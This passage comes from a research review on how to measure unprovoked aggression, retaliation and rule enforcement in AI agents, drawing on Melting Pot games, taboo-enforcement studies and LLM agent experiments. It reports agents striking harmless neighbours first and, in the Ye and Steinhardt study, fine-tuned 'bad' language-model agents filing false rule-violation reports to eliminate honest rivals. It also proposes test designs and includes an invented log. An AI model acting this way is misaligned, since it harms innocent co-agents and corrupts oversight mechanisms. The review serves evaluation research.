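| First strike | A child is hit by a ball and shoves a classmate who was only standing nearby | A child takes a classmate's lunch because he wants it |
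| Retaliation | A child shoves back in anger | A child shoves back so that nobody will try it again |

Taylor's game controls the order of attacks, which separates the rows of this table but not the columns. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* acknowledges that the game does not directly distinguish reactive from proactive aggression. Some researchers nevertheless treat the early trials as a measure of proactive aggression. *Threat-Avoidance Tendencies Moderate the Link Between Serotonin Transporter Genetic Variation*, for example, counts settings in the first seven trials as instrumental aggression, meaning aggression used to get something. Results from Lobbestael's team do not support matching the early trials to proactive aggression alone. Settings before the first provocation correlated with people's reports of both kinds of aggression, and the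 two correlations did not differ significantly.

One theory traces the difference between reactive and proactive aggression to how people process a social situation. They notice cues, interpret them, think of possible responses, choose one and carry it out. Reactive aggressors tend to go wrong in the first two steps, often by seeing an accident as deliberate. Proactive aggressors read the situation well but expect aggression to get them what they want.

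### Four prompted children

In *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, Fu (2026) used this theory to write personas for DeepSeek-V3, an older language model. The model played four eight-year-old boys. Alex is reactive, Bailey is proactive, Casey is both and David is non-aggressive. Each boy faced eight situations involving a classmate called Leo. In one, Leo pushes the boy during an argument, and in another, Leo leaves behind a pencil case that the boy has long wanted.

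Every run had four turns. The boy reacted, the model supplied Leo's response or a new development, the boy acted again, and then gave a final reaction. Fu ran each boy through each situation 60 times, for a total of 1,920 runs. A language model then rated the boys' behaviour without being given the theory behind the personas.

Average ratings from 0 to 10:

| Boy | Persona | Retaliation | Anger | Selfishness |
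|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Reactive | 7.43 | 7.32 | 5.98 |
| Bailey | Proactive | 0.62 | 1.36 | 6.87 |
| Casey | Both | 7.58 | 5.27 | 8.22 |
| David | Non-aggressive | 0.08 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

The ratings fit the theory, and most were consistent across random seeds. Fu concludes that such agents can reproduce distinct types of aggression and could help researchers try out questionnaires and interventions.

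However, the persona prompts already specify most of these results. Alex's prompt describes him as lashing out before he can think and almost always assuming that others hurt him on purpose. Bailey's describes him as not fighting back once he sees that an injury was accidental, because it would gain him nothing. Fu presents the independent rating as a safeguard against circularity. It keeps the rater from scoring Alex as angry just because the theory predicts it, but the model can still write an angry Alex because the prompt asks for one. Consistency across seeds likewise shows that the model reliably follows its instructions.

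Aggression that an agent learns in training is a different problem because nobody has written down what triggers it, and the purpose of the test is to find out. Fu's study cannot show how DeepSeek-V3 itself tends to respond, because all four boys have a detailed personality and even David's prompt tells him to solve conflicts peacefully. The study also doesn't fully control the provocation, since Leo's later behaviour depends on what the boy has just done.

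Prompted agents could still help check a scoring method. If a test cannot distinguish Alex from Bailey, it is unlikely to detect a subtler difference between two trained agents. To study the model's own behaviour, a tester would remove the personas, fix Leo's actions in advance and, for each situation, add a matching version in which Leo does no harm.

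## Grid worlds with inert, peaceful and aggressive neighbours

When players can walk around, it is harder to match a harmful situation with a harmless one, because players meet at different times and places in every episode. Melting Pot's Territory games partly solve this by giving an agent neighbours that do nothing, mostly tolerate it, or attack. The beam in these games does direct harm, whereas in the suite's matrix games it only starts an encounter.

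### Painting walls and removing players

Players in Territory earn reward by painting walls in their own colour. Agapiou and colleagues set the paint to dry after 25 steps, after which the wall rewards its owner at random, about once every 100 steps. A player with 20 dry walls can expect a reward about every five steps. Players paint a wall by touching it or by throwing paint up to two squares, far enough to colour the other side of a double wall.

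Each player also has a zapping beam. Two zaps permanently destroy a wall, leaving a gap that anyone can walk through. Two zaps also remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all of that player's walls become unclaimed.

The game has three maps. In Inside Out, five players start around the edge of a maze and work inwards. In Open, nine players start close together, some distance from the walls. In Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms that suggest a fair division of the land, and a player has to break through a wall to invade.

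All three maps have inert bots, which never move or paint, and aggressive bots, which invade and zap their neighbours. Only Inside Out has tolerant bots, which claim a moderate territory, mostly put up with their neighbours, and sometimes defend themselves when attacked.

The designers trained the aggressive bots to pursue the game's ordinary reward, with no bonus for zapping, alongside other agents that did earn one, so that the bots would learn to fight. The resulting bots are capable opponents, but some of their zaps may be retaliation or pre-emption, because they trained with neighbours that had a reason to attack them. The tester can't predict when such a bot will attack, or whether it will attack before the agent does, and has to find out from the log.

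### What timed and targeted zaps would show

Suppose the tester records the time and target of every zap. Each kind of neighbour would then reveal something different.

| Neighbours | Maps | What the log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | All three | First strikes, and how early they come |
| Tolerant | Inside Out | First strikes against a neighbour that owns land, and what the agent does if the neighbour fights back |
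| Aggressive | All three | Whether the agent retaliates, flees or gives up its walls, and how long it goes on attacking if the attacker retreats |

The clearest evidence comes from putting one agent among only inert bots. The bots can't harm anyone, so every zap the agent aims at a player is a first strike. Other scenarios put a single inert bot among four or eight focal agents. In these, the target of each zap matters as much as its timing, because most zaps may be between focal agents.

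Calculating the first-strike rate also requires a count of opportunities. A reasonable definition of an opportunity is a step on which the agent's beam is ready and another player is within range. In Open, opportunities can arise almost at once. In Rooms, an agent that never leaves its own room has hardly any, so its lack of attacks is weak evidence of how it would treat a neighbour it could reach. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a team whose agents stayed in their own rooms during training because they had not learned to explore, until the team adjusted a learning rate.

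The published results for Territory, including the contest's scores for Rooms, give average rewards but no count of zaps for any scenario. *Beyond the high score* (2025) profiles the contestants' abilities, but it bases the profiles on those scores.

Measuring the background players' reward would not detect harm to inert neighbours, the most harmless in the suite. An inert bot paints no walls, so it earns nothing whether the agent leaves it alone or removes it in the first minute.

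### Land that nobody has claimed

An inert neighbour poses no threat, but it also leaves its land unclaimed. An agent among eight inert bots can therefore paint walls that nine players would otherwise share. If it behaves differently there than among aggressive bots, the reason could be either the lack of threat or the extra land.

One contest entry shows that this matters in practice. The team monkey_king wrote its Rooms agent as a set of rules that change during the episode.

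| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0–34 | Paints the walls of its own room |
| 35–99 | Keeps watch, repaints walls if a neighbour paints over its own, and zaps anyone who breaks in |
| 100–199 | Also claims unclaimed walls next to its room |
| 200 onwards | Also breaks into the room above if most of the walls there are unclaimed, and attacks anyone inside |

An inert bot's room stays unclaimed unless someone else paints it. From step 200 on, these rules can therefore send the agent in to attack a player that has done nothing. The unclaimed land triggers the attack, so if the same neighbour had painted its walls and then stood still, the agent would have stayed at home. In a test that stopped after 100 steps, the agent would have appeared only to defend itself.

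Tolerant neighbours also change the incentives, because zapping one out of the game releases all the walls it owned, while zapping an inert bot releases none. An agent that attacks tolerant neighbours more often than inert ones may be doing so to take their land. If it attacks inert ones more often, it may be clearing its way to land that is already free.

A tester could separate the effects of unclaimed land and threat by adding a bot that paints a normal share of walls and then stands still. Comparing this bot with the inert one would show the effect of unclaimed land, while comparing it with a bot that paints the same walls and zaps intruders would show the effect of the threat.

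The suite may give high scores for the aggression that the tester is looking for. Agapiou and colleagues write that among inert players in Open it is rational to claim a very large share of the walls, or all of them if the agent has already zapped out its potential competitors. When a single inert bot joins a group of focal agents in Rooms, they expect that whichever agent takes over the bot's land may end up with more than it can defend, which tempts other neighbours to invade. The inert bot's presence could then lead to a wave of zapping in which the bot itself takes no part.

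Agents may also have met inert neighbours in training. Another contest team, Tess-v1, trained its agents for Rooms in four parallel games, and in three of them all the other players were idle. The agents received a reward of 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player. An inert bot is not a held-out partner for such an agent, and if the agent zaps one in a test, it is doing what its designers rewarded it for.

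### When removal ends the record

Permanent removal is a problem for all the measures of retaliation, because the victim of a successful first strike can never strike back. The button game from the human experiments had the same feature, which gave people who feared an attack a strong reason to strike first. Territory is slightly less extreme, since a player survives the first hit and may have time to retaliate.

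An agent's retaliation rate depends partly on whether it has time to respond. Suppose aggressive bots zap an agent in ten episodes. In six of them, a second zap removes the agent before it can respond, and in three of the other four, it zaps back. The agent has retaliated against 30% of the provocations, or 75% of those it survived long enough to answer. The higher figure is closer to what the retaliation rate should measure, but the episodes the agent survived may not be typical, because an agent that fires back quickly is more likely to survive. The tester should therefore report both figures and the number of removals.

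Shooting accuracy also distorts measured persistence. An agent that keeps missing will look much more vindictive than one that retaliates with two accurate shots and stops at once because it has no target left.

Removal can also look like deterrence, because an attacker that has left the game makes no further attacks. Comparing the rewound episodes would then give a positive *D* even if the attacker had learned nothing from the punishment. A tester can avoid this by forcing a single hit in one branch and none in the other, and by preventing a second hit in both. The tester can also make removal temporary, as in Allelopathic Harvest, another Melting Pot game, where a player returns 25 steps after a second zap.

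Aggressive neighbours may leave little to measure. When a lone visitor faced four aggressors in Inside Out, even an agent that Agapiou and colleagues had trained on that scenario did no better than one that acted at random. One possible explanation is that the visitor was removed early, which could be checked in a log.

### Provocation without a zap

Players in Territory can wrong each other before any player fires at another. If two players stand on either side of a double wall and one paints it all the way through, Agapiou and colleagues say the other might reasonably see this as "a somewhat aggressive action". Breaking into a neighbour's room is more serious, because the destroyed wall can never yield reward to anyone again.

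The monkey_king agent distinguishes between these offences. If a neighbour paints over its walls, it repaints them and paints the neighbour's walls too. If a neighbour breaks in, it waits by the gap and zaps the intruder. If the intruder has zapped a wall but no player, the agent's zap would look like a first strike in a log that records only zaps at players. Since the agent's rules are public, a tester could use the agent to check whether a scoring method classifies its actions correctly.

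Claiming too much territory may count as provocation even if no player's walls change colour. In the 2021 version of Open, the unfamiliar visitor ran around claiming as much territory as it could but seldom used its beam. Leibo and colleagues advised that the right response was often to zap it early so that the other players could divide the land by their own convention. The 2022 version replaced this visitor with an aggressive one, so results from the two versions come from different tests, although both are called scenario 0.

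Some agents attack any player they don't recognise as one of their own. The contest team Marlshmallows had its agents begin Rooms with a fixed sequence of turns and paint shots. If an agent saw that a neighbour didn't perform the sequence, it treated the neighbour as an outsider and tried to zap it whenever it was within reach. An inert bot fails this check just as an aggressive one does. In self-play, every player performs the sequence, so the agents have no outsiders to attack. A log of those games would look peaceful, even though the same agents would strike first against harmless neighbours. A tester who suspects such a signal could add a bot that copies the agent's opening moves and then does nothing.

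### Visitors that over-harvest

Commons Harvest, another group of games in the suite, makes damage to shared resources easier to measure. Each apple is worth 1 point. An eaten apple takes an average of 40 steps to regrow if three or more other apples remain within two squares, 200 if two remain, and 1,000 if one remains. If none remain, it never regrows, so whoever eats the last apple in an isolated patch destroys the patch for everyone. Zapping removes a player only temporarily, so a victim can come back and retaliate.

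In the Open version, five focal agents share a field with two visitors, which over-harvest in both scenarios. In scenario 0 the visitors also zap, because they trained beside agents that earned a bonus for zapping. The visitors in scenario 1 are pacifists, because they lost reward every time they used the beam during training. The number of players and the harm to the apples are much the same, so comparing the two scenarios comes close to a controlled test of how agents respond to being zapped.

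If the focal agents zap both pairs equally often, they are probably not retaliating against zaps. If they zap the aggressive pair more, retaliation is plausible but not the only explanation. Agapiou and colleagues note that the aggressive visitors are experienced at dodging. An agent may need several shots to hit one, so the tester should look at how often the agents start an exchange as well as how often they fire. The two pairs are also different neural networks and may move differently. A tighter control would use the aggressive visitors in both conditions and disable their beams in one. The visitors would then behave alike until one of them first tried to zap someone.

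Peaceful in this game does not mean innocent. Agapiou and colleagues recommend zapping the visitors in both scenarios whenever they come too close to a patch, so that they cannot destroy it. When a focal agent zaps a pacifist, it may be attacking a harmless competitor or punishing one that has just ruined a patch. (Agents can also learn in training to treat over-harvesting as an offence.)

In the Closed version, the apples grow in rooms that one player can defend, and the comparison is much less useful. The pacifists over-harvest, while the zapping bots harvest sustainably if they get into a room. An agent that punishes zapping would therefore zap the bots more, and one that punishes over-harvesting would zap the pacifists more. An agent that punished both equally might show no difference, just like one that zaps at random. A good defender also zaps visitors on their way in, before they have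 eaten anything, so its attacks are first strikes even if damage to apples counts as provocation.

A third version, Partnership, has rooms that take two players to defend. Across all three versions, the scenarios combine zapping and harvesting as follows.

| | Never zaps | Zaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-harvests** | Open 1; Closed 0 and 1; Partnership 4 | Open 0 |
| **Harvests sustainably** | None | Closed 2 and 3; Partnership 0 to 3 |

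None of the 11 scenarios has a visitor that harvests sustainably and never zaps. A test for first strikes most needs this kind of visitor, because an agent that attacks it cannot be retaliating for a zap or protecting the apples from over-harvesting. Adding it would also complete the table, so that a tester could measure the response to each offence separately. The designers already know how to train bots to harvest sustainably and how to train them not to zap, but it may be hard to combine the two in an open field, where self-interested bots tend to over-harvest.

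### Attack counts from a Commons Harvest game

Some attack counts exist for the zapping visitors in Open. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) translated Commons Harvest into text so that language models could play it. Their agents ran on GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 choosing the actions. In one experiment, two of these agents played ten games with two bots from scenario 0.

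The bots attacked almost five times as often as the agents, but the agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit someone. Mosquera and colleagues watched the games and saw that the bots fired more when they had no apples in view, sometimes at nothing in particular. A simple count of shots would therefore make the bots look more aggressive than they were. The bots also had more opportunities to attack, because they could fire on any move, while a single decision by an agent, such as going to a distant square, could take up several moves.

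These totals do not show who attacked whom first. In the half of the games where at least one agent earned more than a bot, the agents tended to attack players taking apples from the same tree. They may have been protecting the tree or getting rid of competition. The study did not include the pacifist visitors from scenario 1, which would have shown whether the agents attacked only after being zapped.

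Another experiment recorded which agents were attacked. Three agents played together, and all were warned that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and a danger to the apples. The other two directed 86% of their attacks at him. Each had two possible targets, so random aim would have given about 50%. This is good evidence that the agents chose whom to attack, but it does not show whether they were responding to Pedro's reputation or his behaviour, because he was also instructed to act selfishly. Giving the same reputation to an agent that harvested carefully would separate the two.

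Instructions also affected how much the agents attacked. Those told to be cooperative attacked least and earned least, and Mosquera and colleagues attribute the low earnings mainly to the agents' reluctance to attack. The models seemed to equate cooperation with never attacking, even though zapping is the only way in this game to stop someone from over-harvesting. A low first-strike rate in such an agent may be due more to its prompt than to restraint.

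### A log that keeps both kinds of harm

A useful log has one row for each zap, with the time, the attacker and the target. The row should also record the harm each player has already done to the other, and any damage the target has done to resources the attacker was using. The tester can then apply more than one definition of provocation without rerunning the games.

Here is a short invented log from Commons Harvest, in which A is the agent under test.

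| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 40 | B eats the last apple in a patch where A has been feeding |
| 52 | A zaps B |
| 70 | C zaps A |
| 81 | A zaps C |
| 120 | A zaps D |
| 130 | D zaps A |
| 138 | A zaps D |

A narrow definition of provocation counts only zaps, while a broad one also counts destroying a patch the agent was using. A's four attacks score as follows under each definition.

| A's attack | Target's earlier zaps at A | Patches the target destroyed | A's earlier zaps at target | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
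|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 52, on B | 0 | 1 | 0 | First strike | Provoked |
| Step 81, on C | 1 | 0 | 0 | Provoked | Provoked |
| Step 120, on D | 0 | 0 | 0 | First strike | First strike |
| Step 138, on D | 1 | 0 | 1 | Provoked | Provoked |

A has struck first twice under the narrow definition and once under the broad one. The number of opportunities to strike first also depends on the definition. Suppose A had 40 chances to zap a neighbour that had not zapped it, and 10 of them involved B after the patch was gone. The first-strike rate is 2 in 40, or 5%, under the narrow definition. The broad definition excludes those 10 chances, so the rate is 1 in 30, or about 3%.

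The retaliation rate also depends on the window. If A has 15 steps to respond, it answers every provocation under either definition. If it has 10, only its reply to D is fast enough, and the rate falls to 1 in 2 or 1 in 3, depending on the definition. But a zapped player has to wait before it can act again. If A is out of the game for 5 steps after each hit and the window starts when it returns, its reply to C counts too.

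The attack at step 138 counts as provoked under both definitions, although the column for A's own earlier zaps shows that A started that exchange at step 120. Testers should report such attacks separately, because otherwise an agent that starts fights will often appear to be defending itself.

The broad definition of provocation needs a limit, because every apple one player eats is lost to the others, and a tester who counted any loss as provocation could excuse almost any attack. A natural threshold under the regrowth rules is to count only the eating of an apple that leaves a patch unable to recover. In Territory, the equivalent is destroying a wall. Repainting a wall is harder to classify because the owner can paint it back, so the tester might report results with and without counting repainting as provocation.

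"Provoked" in the table means only that the provocation came first. A may have zapped B at step 52 to have fewer competitors, with no interest in the lost patch. Checking what A could see at the time helps separate this motive from retaliation. Players in these games see nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, so A will miss some of the damage that others do. If A zaps B as often after damage it could not have seen as after damage it could, the damage is probably not the reason. Even if A finds the bare patch later, it cannot tell from the patch who emptied it.

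## Agents that learned to punish rule-breakers

In Commons Harvest, an agent that zaps an over-harvester has itself lost some apples. Agents can also learn to zap players for breaking a rule, even when those players did them no harm. Such a zap is a sanction, which is harm or a fine imposed on a player for breaking a rule that the group enforces. In a log that records only who harmed whom, a sanction of this kind looks exactly like a first strike.

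### A taboo on a poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a foraging game to study how groups learn to enforce rules. They described it in a 2020 paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, and published the final version in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

Eight agents gather berries on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everyone. Berries of one colour are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, its later berries earn only 1 point each. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has great difficulty learning which one caused the drop.

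Each agent can also zap others with a punishing beam. In some versions of the game, certain berries are taboo, and eating one marks a player with a colour change that only the other players can see. Zapping a marked player earns a 35-point bonus and removes the mark.

| Target of the zap | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked player | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked player | +15 | −35 | −20 |

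The group loses points either way, so a taboo benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning to make up for the loss. An agent can also punish many wrong targets and still gain points on average, as long as the chance that each target is marked is above 20/35, or about 57%.

Köster's team compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

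Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo against it, because the zap came much sooner than the poison's effects. Adding the silly rule made them learn faster, and for a while in the middle of training the whole group earned more, even with the losses from the extra punishment. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in three of them, or two after correcting for multiple comparisons.

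Their explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise punishing. An agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid, but chasing and zapping a marked player is the same skill whatever the rule. Among the 15 populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (*r* = −0.79). The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant in the 15 populations with both taboos (*r* = −0.39), so the comparison between the two conditions is better evidence for this explanation than the correlations are.

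Agents punished marked players more as they learned to enforce the taboos, then less as they learned to obey them. When punishment peaked, the groups with the silly rule punished the most. Later they ate the fewest taboo berries, even though twice as many berries around them were taboo.

The poisonous berry harms only the player that eats it, and the other taboo berry harms nobody. Every correct punishment in this game is therefore a first strike, unless the target has zapped someone.

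Agents also punished players who had broken no rule, but they soon learned to do this less because they lost 20 points each time. Köster's team plot these mistakes over training but don't give totals. In the 2020 version, some populations with only the poison taboo went back to frequent mistaken punishment, while those with both taboos did not. If a marked player zaps the unmarked player who punished it, that retaliation is also counted as mistaken punishment, along with badly aimed shots and unprovoked attacks.

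### Responding to the mark or to the act

Köster's team tested what individual agents had learned by putting each one in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a single marked player. The agent had 30 steps to act and could not learn during the test. Agents from groups with the silly rule zapped the marked player sooner than agents from groups with only the poison taboo.

This is close to a controlled test for first strikes, because the marked player has done nothing to the agent. Repeating it with an unmarked player would show how much of the zapping depends on the mark.

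The mark also limits what we can conclude from the result about how agents would treat strangers. The game marks rule-breakers automatically, so agents only have to learn that zapping players of a certain colour earns reward. In a group without marks, the same agent might watch someone eat a taboo berry and do nothing. It might also attack a harmless stranger with the wrong colour. A tester can check for both behaviours with two scripted co-players, one that eats the taboo berry without changing colour and one that has the mark from the start and eats nothing.

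### Learning a rule by watching who gets zapped

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the built-in list of taboos, so their agents had to work out from the punishments what the group punishes.

Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the game records whether it zaps the other agent. A zap counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives the full record, including what the first agent could see just before it chose. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates from a scene whether the group would zap.

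The agent then earns a bonus for punishing in line with the group and pays a penalty for punishing out of line:

| | Classifier predicts a zap | Classifier predicts no zap |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent zaps** | +*α* | −*β* |
| **Agent holds fire** | 0 | 0 |

In one of the two games, *α* is 1, *β* is 2 and an apple is worth 1, so an approved zap gives the same reward as eating an apple.

A punishment can count as the group's norm even if agents rarely carry it out. In training, zaps have the same total weight as decisions not to fire, although zaps are much rarer. The classifier should therefore predict a zap wherever agents fire more often than average. Suppose they take 2% of all opportunities to fire, but 5% of opportunities to hit a blue player. Zapping blue players would then earn the bonus.

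The beam works differently from Köster's. The first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50. A second hit before the mark fades removes the player for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant berries in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. In a version of another game, Clean Up, agents have to concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution before apples will grow. Agents take on the colour of their latest work, and a grey agent is usually one that eats without working.

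Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more than groups of ordinary learners. The total number of zaps hardly changed in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up. The agents' targets also changed. In Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the classifier were more likely than groups of ordinary learners to punish players who departed from the group's usual work.

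The rule isn't necessarily a good one, since some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. Agents in these games also zap each other to compete for food, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early norm may be as simple as zapping anyone who might take a visible berry. An agent that follows this norm is enforcing the group's rule and taking food from its neighbours at the same time.

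The design also makes it hard for an agent to adjust to a new group. Vinitsky's team stopped training the classifier partway through the run. When they kept training it in Clean Up, earnings rose early and then fell quickly. They suspect that the classifier may forget a rule once everyone obeys it, because it no longer gets examples of violations. A frozen classifier keeps the rule, but an agent that moves to another group will still judge others by what its old group punished.

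### When enforcement becomes a weapon

These agents were small networks that learned everything inside one game. Language models can read a rule, which makes it easier to test whether they enforce it honestly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three simulated settings. Agents competed for votes on social media posts or for users of a chatbot service, or fished from a shared lake. Each agent read the rules and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing from then on.

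Half the agents in each run were "bad". The researchers had fine-tuned some of them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They prompted others to win at all costs and, in some versions, to misuse the reports. A separate language model judged who had broken a rule, so the researchers could tell accurate reports from false ones.

A false report that removes a rule-abiding rival is a first strike, even though it looks like a sanction. The fine-tuned bad agents filed many such reports in the social media and chatbot settings, although nobody had trained them to. Rule-abiding agents disappeared nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishing setting, however, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports.

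Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what the agents stood to gain. An agent competing for votes gains by removing any competitor, rule-breaker or not, while an agent fishing in a shared lake gains by removing competitors that overfish. Accurate punishment is therefore weak evidence of good intentions when it also benefits the punisher. A test of enforcement should include an innocent player whose removal would benefit the agent.

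The researchers then compared five ways of handling reports. The scores below, for the fine-tuned bad agents, measure how well each method removes rule-breakers while sparing everyone else. Random removal would score 1.

| Method | What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbot | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The accused is removed | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
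| Backfire | As above, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | Reports count for more if the reporter has been reliable | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reliability of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

EscRepVote replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so each false report adds a larger penalty than the one before. If *k* is 3, an agent starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent.

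Backfire did worse than chance in the chatbot setting because it treats an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. An agent that sincerely enforces a rule from somewhere else would face the same problem. All its reports would be false by local standards, so EscRepVote would soon ignore it along with the liars. That would protect the group, but a developer still could not tell whether a liar or a sincere enforcer had caused the trouble.

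### One zap, three verdicts

Suppose agent A comes from a group that punishes eating red berries. It joins strangers who have no such rule, sees one of them, B, eat a red berry, and zaps B.

| Judged by | Verdict on A | What the verdict is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Who harmed whom first | First strike | Measuring the danger to strangers |
| A's home rule | Sanction | Explaining the attack and predicting the next one |
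| The hosts' rule | Attack on an innocent player | Deciding whether A can stay in this group |

Everyone who judges by the order of harm will reach the same verdict from the log. But they will also reach that verdict about A's behaviour at home, where zapping may be what keeps others away from poison.

The home rule is the most useful guide for a developer who wants to fix the problem. Based on this rule, we can expect A to leave players alone if they eat green berries, so A needs to learn where the rule applies and might not need general training against attacking. But the rule doesn't excuse A's attack. B had no way of knowing the rule, and if it did excuse the attack, a developer could justify any attack by first training the agent in a group that approved of it.

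The hosts' rule matters most for deployment because the hosts have to live with A. But an agent can follow that rule and still do serious harm. If the hosts routinely rob anyone who plants blue berries, a newcomer that joins in is following their rule. Evaluators should therefore report the first-strike rate alongside any score for following the rules.

Even if A and the hosts share a rule, they may enforce it differently. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the term "metanorms" for informal rules about how to enforce other rules, and notes that they vary substantially across human societies. The hosts might also disapprove of eating red berries but respond with a warning, in which case A would correctly identify the offence but choose the wrong punishment.

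### When the stranger hits back

Now suppose B zaps A in return, and A zaps B again. B's zap is counter-punishment if B attacks A for having punished it. Whether A's first zap was a punishment depends on the rule.

| Event | By order of harm | By A's home rule | By the hosts' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B eats a red berry | No harm | Offence | No offence |
| A zaps B | First strike | Sanction | First strike |
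| B zaps A | Retaliation | Counter-punishment | Retaliation |
| A zaps B again | Renewed attack by the player who started | Defence of the rule | Renewed attack by the player who started |

Under the definitions used for the other tests, B is the retaliator, because eating the berry did A no harm. If the berry had been the last in a patch that A was using, the answer could change.

Neither A nor B has started a fight by its own standards. They can start a feud without either making a mistake, whereas a feud between two tit-for-tat players has to begin with a mistaken defection. Correcting A's and B's aim or memory would not end their feud.

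The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, might offer a formal way to divide blame between two players. The calculation starts with both players behaving properly, then switches them one at a time to what they actually did. Each player's blame is the loss its switch adds, averaged over the two possible orders.

In this example, B may eat anything and neither player should ever zap. A zaps first and B zaps back. At Köster's cost of 55 points for zapping an unmarked player, the total loss is 110 points.

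If A switches first, its zap adds 55, and B's reply then adds another 55. If B switches first, it adds nothing because it has no attack to answer, and A's switch then adds all 110. Averaged over the two orders, A is responsible for 82.5 points (75%) and B for 27.5 (25%).

These shares depend entirely on what counts as proper behaviour.

| Proper behaviour | A's blame | B's blame |
|---|---|---|
| B may eat red berries and may hit back | 100% | 0% |
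| B may eat red berries, and nobody should zap | 75% | 25% |
| B should avoid red berries, and nobody should zap | 50% | 50% |
| B should avoid red berries, and A should zap offenders | 0% | 100% |

The formula still helps once a group has agreed on its rules, especially when many players contribute to the same harm. It can't be used to choose between A's rule and the hosts' rule, because someone has to pick one before calculating.

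### Testing for misplaced enforcement

Tests can better answer the narrower question of why A zapped B. To answer it, the tester needs to compare cases where the same stranger has and has not done what the rule forbids, both in groups that have the rule and in groups that don't.

B should be a scripted co-player that never zaps and does not change colour. It eats either a red berry or a green one, in the same place and in full view of A. There should be plenty of both, so that A has no reason to compete for them. Copying the episode just before B eats, then running one copy with a red berry and one with a green berry, keeps everything else equal.

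The hosts can be scripted too. In one group they avoid red berries and zap anyone who eats them. In the other they eat red berries but zap anyone who eats yellow ones. Both groups should zap equally often, because otherwise A might attack more in the first group just because it saw more zapping there. A watches the hosts for a while before B arrives.

How often A zaps B would then point to different explanations:

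| Explanation | No red rule, B eats green | No red rule, B eats red | Red rule, B eats green | Red rule, B eats red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the hosts' rule | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Misplaced enforcement | Low | High | Low | High |
| Plain aggression | High | High | High | High |

Real agents may combine these. For example, rates of 20%, 70%, 20% and 90% would suggest some plain aggression, strong enforcement of the home rule, and a small additional response to the hosts' rule. Testing only with the group that punishes eating red berries cannot reveal misplaced enforcement, because the home rule and the hosts' rule require the same zap.

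The tester should also run an agent trained the same way as A except for the red-berry rule. If this agent zaps B as often as A does for eating red berries among hosts who allow it, the home rule does not explain A's zapping.

One possible reason is that the agent has misread the group's rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, had a newcomer watch three experienced agents and work out which of 68 possible rules they followed. When the group followed five rules, the newcomer identified 83% of them after 300 steps, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. It sometimes mistook a coincidence for a rule. For instance, the experienced agents never moved around when the river was very dirty, because they regularly cleaned it before it got that bad. The agents in this study did not punish anyone, but a newcomer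 that enforced every rule it accepted would attack others for breaking rules that did not exist.

A newcomer who arrives with a strong belief in a rule from home also needs time to unlearn it. In Bayesian learning, each observation multiplies the odds in favour of a rule by the ratio of how likely the observation is with the rule to how likely it is without it. Suppose A arrives 95% sure that its hosts forbid red berries, and the hosts would eat one ten times as often without the rule as with it. A's confidence falls to 66% after it sees one red berry eaten, 16% after two and 2% after three.

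The tester can therefore vary how many red berries A sees the hosts eat before B arrives. If A stops zapping as it sees more of this, it was probably enforcing a rule it wrongly treated as shared by the hosts. If A keeps zapping at the same rate, it may be unable to update the rule, as with Vinitsky's frozen classifier, or it may be zapping out of habit. An agent with Köster's training might expect to gain 15 points for each zap, but with the bonus switched off it loses 20. The tester therefore has to establish whether A has learned this before interpreting its persistence as a commitment to the rule.

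To test for counter-punishment, the tester has a scripted host zap A once, either just after A eats a berry that the hosts forbid or just after it eats one they allow. The tester forces A's choice of berry but lets it respond freely to the zap. If A retaliates only after eating the allowed berry, it accepts sanctions but resists undeserved attacks. If it retaliates equally in both cases, it either disregards the hosts' rule when retaliating or has not learned the rule. The tester can find out which by checking whether A avoids the forbidden berry when it is free to choose.

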